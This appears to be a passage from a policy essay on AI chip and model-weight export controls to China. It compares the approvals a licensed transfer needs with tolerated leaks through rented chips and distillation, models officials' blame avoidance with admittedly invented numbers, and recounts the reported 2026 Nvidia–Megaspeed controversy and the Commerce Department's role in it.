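Smuggling is harder to classify because BIS has so few staff. Holland's later article, *Forbearance* (2016), sets out methods for separating governments that can't enforce a law from those that won't. The distinction is unclear even in principle, since her earlier paper points out that a government can withhold resources to avoid enforcement. BIS's small budget is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that the government can't enforce the controls, though nobody has shown that officials kept the budget small to avoid enforcing them.

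### The approvals each route needs

Suppose an American laboratory wants to send closed weights to a Chinese company on the Entity List, a transfer that almost always needs a license. The Chinese company could instead rent chips abroad and distill an American model through false accounts. It would get a less useful model than the original, but far fewer people would have to agree.

| Who decides | Licensed transfer of weights | Leak through rented chips and distillation |
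|---|---|---|
| The American laboratory | Executives agree, and someone signs the application | Nobody agrees, and the laboratory may be trying to stop it |
| BIS | Must approve or refuse | Can simply do nothing |
| State, Defense and Energy | Can each review the application and object | Can urge action, but nobody has to consult them |
| Senior officials and the president | Settle any disagreement between departments | Get involved only if someone pushes for action |
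| Treasury | Must grant an exemption if the transfer is part of a joint laboratory | No approval |
| BIS again | Must license advanced chips sent to China to run the model | No license for remote use of chips abroad before November 2026 |
| Congress | No vote, but receives the names of the applicant and recipient afterwards | No vote and no report |
| Chinese authorities | May have to license technology that China sends in return | No approval of an exchange, because China sends nothing |

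Even the simplest license involves the laboratory, BIS and up to three other departments. The president could overrule the departments, but would then be personally responsible for the decision. Leaving a leak alone requires no action from any American office in the table.

However, closing a leak also requires approvals. A new rule has to get through many of the same departments, and any of them may want to protect a trade negotiation or an important exporter. A reluctant department can therefore help block a transfer one year and help keep a leak open the next. Commerce has particular influence over the Entity List because, although several departments vote on additions, it chairs the committee and publishes the rule that makes a listing official.

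Opponents of a transfer can attack the license, or use the Congressional Review Act against a general policy that favors such licenses, but those who want to close a leak usually have to write their own bill and find the votes for it. This makes leaving a leak easier than approving a transfer. The difference shrinks when officials put their tolerance of a leak in writing, as they did for the Diffusion Rule and the Affiliates Rule, because opponents can then attack that document.

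### A rough calculation of political cost

An official's expected political cost can be written as:

expected cost = E × R × P

E is the chance that the matter becomes widely known, R is the chance that Congress or the public then holds the official responsible, and P is the penalty. The numbers below are invented, with the penalty for an ordinary approved transfer set at 100.

| Case | E | R | P | Expected cost |
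|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved transfer | 1.0 | 0.9 | 100 | 90 |
| Leak with no clear record of warnings | 0.5 | 0.2 | 100 | 10 |
| Leak after written warnings | 0.9 | 0.5 | 100 | 45 |
| Leak after written warnings, with suspicion of a cover-up | 0.9 | 0.5 | 250 | 112.5 |
| Approved transfer by a president known as a hawk | 1.0 | 0.9 | 34 | about 31 |

If the penalties are equal, leaving the leak can hardly be the riskier choice, because neither E nor R can exceed one. If the official had no clear warning, the penalty for the leak would have to exceed 900 before approval became the safer choice. After written warnings, the threshold drops to 200. Warning an official by memo therefore changes the calculation a great deal, even if the same amount of technology leaks.

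The last row uses a ratio from the Mattes and Weeks experiment, in which a hawkish president lost about a third as much approval for conciliation as a dovish one. With these numbers, openly approving a transfer would hurt the hawk less politically than ignoring a well-documented leak, but more than ignoring an obscure one.

A political appointee who expects to leave after three years can reasonably hope that a leak will become widely known only after they have left. If a leak has a 20 percent chance of becoming widely known each year, the chance over three years is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. Over ten years it is about 89 percent.

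Approving a transfer might also do the president less political damage than the table shows, if the president defends it well. Miller and Reeves, in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*, found that executives facing a crisis did better by accepting responsibility than by deflecting blame, because people then thought more highly of their leadership. But they also found that executives are generally better off avoiding the crisis, and approving a transfer would invite one.

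The calculation leaves out both any benefit to the country and the drawbacks of closing the leak. The second omission is serious because officials who knew about the rented chips were choosing whether to close the leak, and there is no sign that any of them thought of it as a substitute for an approved transfer. The calculation can explain why a leak survives while a proposal for sharing goes nowhere, but it doesn't show that anyone chose one over the other.

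### The Nvidia and Megaspeed affair

In November 2026, a leak that officials had known about for two years became a national scandal. It involved Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips and served Chinese customers.

*US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026), an AFP report in The Express Tribune, gives the official chronology from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 over possible export violations and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put the company on a "no sell" list and federal agents inspected it in person. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

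Megaspeed kept importing Nvidia chips after Nvidia's 2025 ban, according to a Bloomberg finding cited in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). The $787m figure alone doesn't show who sold Megaspeed the chips or whether any went on to China.

On 29 October 2026, the New York Times reported that American intelligence agencies believed a former Megaspeed executive was passing information to Beijing and had a close relationship with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Huang then acknowledged to Nvidia that he had been intimate with her, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026), and the board opened an investigation. He resigned on 12 November and returned to the job 11 days later. Nvidia's shares fell 10 percent before the market opened on the day he resigned, the Associated Press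 reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026).

By early December, investigators had established much less than the headlines suggested.

| Claim | Who made it | Response or status |
|---|---|---|
| Huang had an affair with a former Megaspeed executive | News reports | Huang acknowledged it |
| She was passing information to Beijing | US intelligence agencies, according to the New York Times | China denied it, and no charges were public |
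| The relationship compromised Nvidia's secrets or national security | Raised as a concern by lawmakers | Nvidia said it had no reason to believe so |
| Megaspeed diverted restricted chips to China | News reports, with US and Singaporean investigations under way | Megaspeed said there was no evidence, and no charges were public |
| Commerce held up action against Megaspeed | Treasury Secretary Bessent on the record, and unnamed officials | Commerce said it had acted "strictly by the book" |

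An earlier version of the AP story, carried by MPR News (2026), also reported that Megaspeed had promised to cooperate and had hired an American law firm to count its chips. EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Before Senate Banking Committee* (2026) reports that Nvidia has received subpoenas, but that prosecutors are treating it as a witness rather than the focus of their smuggling cases.

#### What happened inside the government

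In a television interview the day after Huang resigned, Bessent said that Treasury, State, the Department of War and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months. "But Commerce has the pen," he added (quoted in Mollman, 2026, *Trump's inner circle throws Howard Lutnick under the bus*).

The more dramatic details come from unnamed officials. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) cites six sources who said that President Trump approved action against suspected chip diversion in May, in August and on 5 November, and that Lutnick's department failed to carry it out each time. Lutnick reportedly warned at the November meeting that the controls "will start a trade war with China". A companion article, *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026), reports that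 White House and intelligence officials had pressed Commerce about Megaspeed since the fall of 2025. A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick.

Accounts also differ on why the case moved to the Justice Department. The joint statement describes the move as a normal step after the inspection. The New York Times, citing unnamed officials, reported that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Commerce investigators in August 2025 and claimed to have permission from Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. The case later moved at the Justice Department's request, according to the summary in Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Even if Nvidia lobbied the investigators, prosecutors may have had good reasons to take over.

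BIS filed its rule on remote access to chips on 16 November, four days after the resignation. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) relays Politico's view that the announcement, by crediting Treasury and the National Security Council, showed that the White House had bypassed Lutnick. Plans for such a rule predated the scandal, which probably only sped it up.

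#### How well the theory fits

Until October 2026, events roughly fit the theory. Bloomberg raised questions about Megaspeed in December 2025, and the company denied wrongdoing. If Megaspeed was diverting chips to China, no official had signed a license allowing it, and an official who faced questions could point to a suspect company and a continuing investigation.

The scandal made it more likely that someone in the government would take the blame. The accusations about chips were already public, but now reporters wanted to know who had been warned and when. Caputo and Curi's sources said that in May senior officials had received a classified memo on Huang's relationship. Sharing responsibility protects departments from blame only while they all keep quiet, and Bessent had good reason to speak. In Weaver's terms, he passed the buck to the department that had the power to act.

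Lutnick seems to have come closer to losing his job over Megaspeed, a leak, than over the H200 chip sales to China that his department had licensed, which counts against the theory. The administration had approved those sales openly. Senators Warren and Banks asked Commerce to reconsider Nvidia's licenses in March, as IANS notes, but the approvals continued. However, the Megaspeed story involved a suspected spy and the head of one of the world's most valuable companies, and would have drawn attention whatever Commerce had done. It is one unusual case and a poor basis for estimating the usual penalty.

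Lutnick's reported motive doesn't fit the blame-avoidance explanation well either. If the unnamed officials are right, he was worried about a trade war with China, a policy concern that has little to do with voters' negativity bias. Blame avoidance explains how he could delay for so long with little political damage, but not why he wanted to.

Some of the delay may also have an innocent explanation. Putting Megaspeed on a public blacklist could have alerted people whom prosecutors were still investigating, and Bessent did not include Justice among the departments he said favored a listing. Commerce has not publicly given that reason, so this is a guess.

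The final penalty is still unknown. Trump said on 16 November that Lutnick was "doing a very good job". Lutnick is due to give the Senate Banking Committee a sworn, transcribed interview on 17 December. *Lutnick looks forward to ‘clearing the air’ on Nvidia on 17 December* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the committee arranged the interview after its chairman threatened to compel him.

### What a government gives up by relying on leaks

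A leak would provide very little of what a president would need to keep a balance of power by sharing AI. Under the January 2026 rule on H200 chips, summarized by Baker McKenzie, BIS can demand independent testing and checks on remote users before it approves a sale, but it can't impose these conditions on a smuggler. Smugglers also choose the recipients, so the technology may go to a military contractor that pays well instead of a civilian laboratory with good security.

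China gives nothing in return for a leak. Washington could have asked for inspections, safety data or access to a Chinese model in exchange for a license, but it can't ask for anything in exchange for something it denies providing. Leaks also make it harder for Washington to know what China has, and Goldstein and Salib's proposal depends on each government knowing that the other has no better model. If American analysts can't tell how many smuggled chips are running in China, they may overestimate Chinese abilities and call for a faster race.

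Exposing a leak can also lead to stricter law than an open policy would have. The November chip rule affects companies with no connection to Megaspeed, such as those shipping chips to Brazil. Scandals tend to widen too. Senator Tom Cotton called the Megaspeed controversy "just the tip of the iceberg", Talking Points Memo reported in an article that also discussed Nvidia modules found in Russian weapons. If Congress passes the chip bills in this mood, a later president will have less legal room to approve an exchange. A leak can therefore make approval harder, even for people who tolerated the leak only because approval already looked impossible.

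There is also little reason to expect Beijing to be grateful for a leak. Chinese companies had rented American chips abroad for years, yet when Washington began tightening the controls, China's foreign ministry complained that this disrupted global supply chains. Public complaints don't show what Chinese leaders think privately, but those leaders could easily have concluded that Washington could not control its own companies. If so, they would have more reason to press for further gaps in the controls than to offer concessions.

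Approving a transfer could look weak too, especially if China gave nothing in return. But an American president could publicly state the reason for it and the conditions for further transfers. A Chinese leader who doubted the reason could test it by asking for the next version of the model.
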